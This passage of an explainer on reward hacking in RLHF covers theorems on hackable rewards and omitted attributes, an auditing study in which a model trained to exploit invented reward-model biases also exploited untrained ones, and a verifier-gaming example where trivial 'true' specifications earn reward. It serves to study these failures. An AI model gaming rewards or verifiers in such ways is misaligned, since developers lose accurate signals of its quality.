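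The main theorem generalises this to settings with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It requires the set of available policies to contain an open set, which roughly means that around some policy, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another available policy. An unhackable pair of rewards must then rank all available policies identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same value. The theorem still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are available, because those sets also contain open sets.

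A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average quality of 1 and an average score of 1. A policy that gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time has an average quality of 0.8 and an average score of 1.2. The second policy scores higher even though its answers are worse on average.

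Yet the idealised training process would never make answers worse with this reward model. Better answers always score higher, so the covariance between quality and score can't be negative, and average quality can't fall as η grows. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a real language model. Even with billions of parameters, a model can't make every possible small change to its probabilities over an astronomically larger number of texts, so the policies it can represent don't contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that only some policy sets without an open subset allow a useful unhackable reward.

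An earlier theorem states that, for a finite set of policies, any reward forms an unhackable pair with some second reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies must not all lie on one line when described by how often they take each action in each state. With only two policies, for example, any second reward that distinguishes them either ranks them as the first does or reverses that ranking.

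In principle, then, an imperfect proxy could still be safe for developers choosing among a few finished models. But the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and finding one could require already knowing the models' true quality.

### When the reward leaves out something people value

An incomplete reward can cause harm even if it doesn't reward any bad feature. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an optimizer that controls several things a person values but is rewarded for only some of them. In one example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, but limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100.

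Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the reward counts only the first two. If optimization raises those two evenly and lowers the others evenly, all four reach 5 and the total rises to 20. Optimization then continues until the first two reach about 7.1 and the others reach zero, and the total falls to 14.1. The person gains at first but ends up worse off than at the start.

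Their main theorem gives conditions under which such a decline is certain and can go below any chosen level. More of each attribute must always be better for the person and use more resources, and the reward must increase with every attribute it includes. For any chosen level of value, the feasible states at least that good must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing any attribute far enough makes the state either impossible or worse than that level. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough, and optimization must continue towards the highest possible reward.

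The condition on how far attributes can fall matters a lot. If diversity and well-being couldn't drop below 3 in the example, the first two attributes would reach about 6.4 each and the total would end at 18.8, better than at the start. There may similarly be limits on how much readability or relevance a chatbot's answers can lose. The KL penalty can also stop optimization long before the reward reaches its maximum.

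The theorem applies most directly to rubrics that leave out something readers value. The medical policy showed a similar trade-off when it gained completeness but lost correctness and conciseness, although that experiment didn't test the theorem's conditions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a person can avoid the decline by changing the reward often enough to cover whatever currently matters most. In the example, the person would reward the first two attributes until all four reached 5, then stop. The proof assumes that the optimizer doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to respond. The person must also know which attributes matter most.

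*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) concludes more broadly that optimized AI systems always put too little effort into qualities the evaluation leaves out. Besides their stated axioms, Wang and Huang assume that a policy divides a fixed budget of effort among qualities, guided partly by the reward and partly by the developers' real priorities.

Suppose an answer has two equally important qualities, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With ten units of effort, an even split gives a total quality of 4.47. If developers' priorities and a reward that covers only one quality influence the policy equally, the policy spends 8 units on the rewarded quality and 2 on the other, for a total of 4.24. This is below the best possible result, as the theorem requires. But if the starting model split its effort 9 to 1, its total quality was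 4, so training still improved its answers.

Wang and Huang also argue that coverage gets worse when a model uses many tools, because tools can interact. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality to check, ten tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. Five checks per tool would then cover 91% of the qualities with ten tools, but only 10% with 100. These figures assume that each quality needs its own check, but a test of whether the whole task succeeded might cover many interactions at once.

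### Transfer to biases outside the training examples

A policy might also learn a general habit of exploiting reward models, so training on some biases could affect others. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained a language model on documents that described them. When they then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, it also exploited the other five.

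A checklist limited to the 47 trained biases would have missed the other five, which the model exploited without direct training. But the model had information about all 52 from the documents, so the experiment shows transfer from practised biases to others described in the documents. It doesn't show that a policy can discover biases nobody has described.

### Could the score's own inputs be the checklist?

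A reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of a finite list of internal numbers, 4,096 of them in a model built on Llama 3.1 8B. If the error had zero covariance with each of these numbers across the current policy's answers, it would also have zero covariance with the score, and the mean error would not be growing at that point in training.

Those numbers don't make a readable checklist, though. Each depends on the whole prompt and answer in a complicated way, and a developer who knows its weight still doesn't know which answers make it large. To calculate a number's covariance with the error, the developer would also need to know each answer's true quality.

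With that information, a single check would be enough. As long as Cov(R, S) is not negative in the current policy's answers, a small increase in η won't lower average quality. Developers can estimate the covariance by having a stronger or independent judge score a sample of answers, but they have to repeat the check as the policy changes, and the result is only as reliable as the judge. A complete check is therefore easier to find than a complete list of features, but it depends on the measurement that the reward model was meant to replace.

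### Could limited optimization make the gaps harmless?

Training may stop before it makes a rare unlisted feature common. Suppose a feature appears in one answer in a million and receives an undeserved bonus of 1 point. With β at 0.5, the feature becomes about seven times as common, which is still negligible. With β at 0.1 it appears in about 2% of answers, and with β at 0.05 in more than 99%. Best-of-16 selection can make it at most 16 times as common.

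Weak optimization therefore protects against rare features, but much less against common ones, as the earlier example of the compliment showed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that keeping optimization weak with a KL penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. The paper's alternative steers training towards solutions where small changes to the policy have little effect on the reward, because the reward model is likely to be more accurate there.

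Repeated training can also remove the protection. If developers train with β at 0.1, then start a second round from the resulting model with the same reward model and β, the idealised result matches one round with β at 0.05. Each round appears to stay close to its starting model, but the rare feature still comes to dominate the responses.

### Could a short list catch most of the harm?

An incomplete list may still be very useful. Suppose the reward model's error is independent of quality and has a variance of 1.0, and the listed features account for 0.9 of that variance. If developers remove that part without creating new errors, the mean error initially grows a tenth as fast.

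Errors that account for little of the variance can still pose a large risk. Suppose one answer in a million gets an undeserved bonus of 20 points. This adds only about 0.0004 to the variance, so it would hardly affect an ordinary test, but with β at 1, such answers would make up more than 99% of the trained policy's output. Whether a short list catches most of the harm therefore depends partly on how large the rarest errors are.

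Little direct evidence shows how much harm a typical list would catch. Retraining the counselling reward model didn't stop the decline in quality, but some of the listed habits may have remained. To measure a list's value, researchers would need to compare the loss of quality with and without its corrections at the same level of optimization.

### Do verifiable rewards avoid the problem?

Replacing the reward model with a program that checks the result avoids errors learned from people's preferences, but developers must still specify everything they want. Shapira and colleagues argue that a bias in such a reward is best understood as a failure to specify the task correctly, because a correct verifier would distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

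*SpecRL* (2026) gives an example from formal verification. A language model writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it. Every program meets a specification that requires only "true", so passing it gives no information about what the program does. The verifier is correct to accept this specification, but the model can earn more reward for it than for a useful one that fails verification.

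The researchers therefore give no reward for trivial specifications, or for answers that change the original program or add assumptions that bypass the proof. These rules are also a checklist, and a rule that checked only for the word "true" would miss an equally empty requirement, such as that a whole number must be either even or odd.

A verifier can be complete for a narrow task. If a user needs only the product of two numbers, comparing the answer with the correct product is enough. But if the user is a student who also needs to understand the method, that comparison doesn't assess the explanation.
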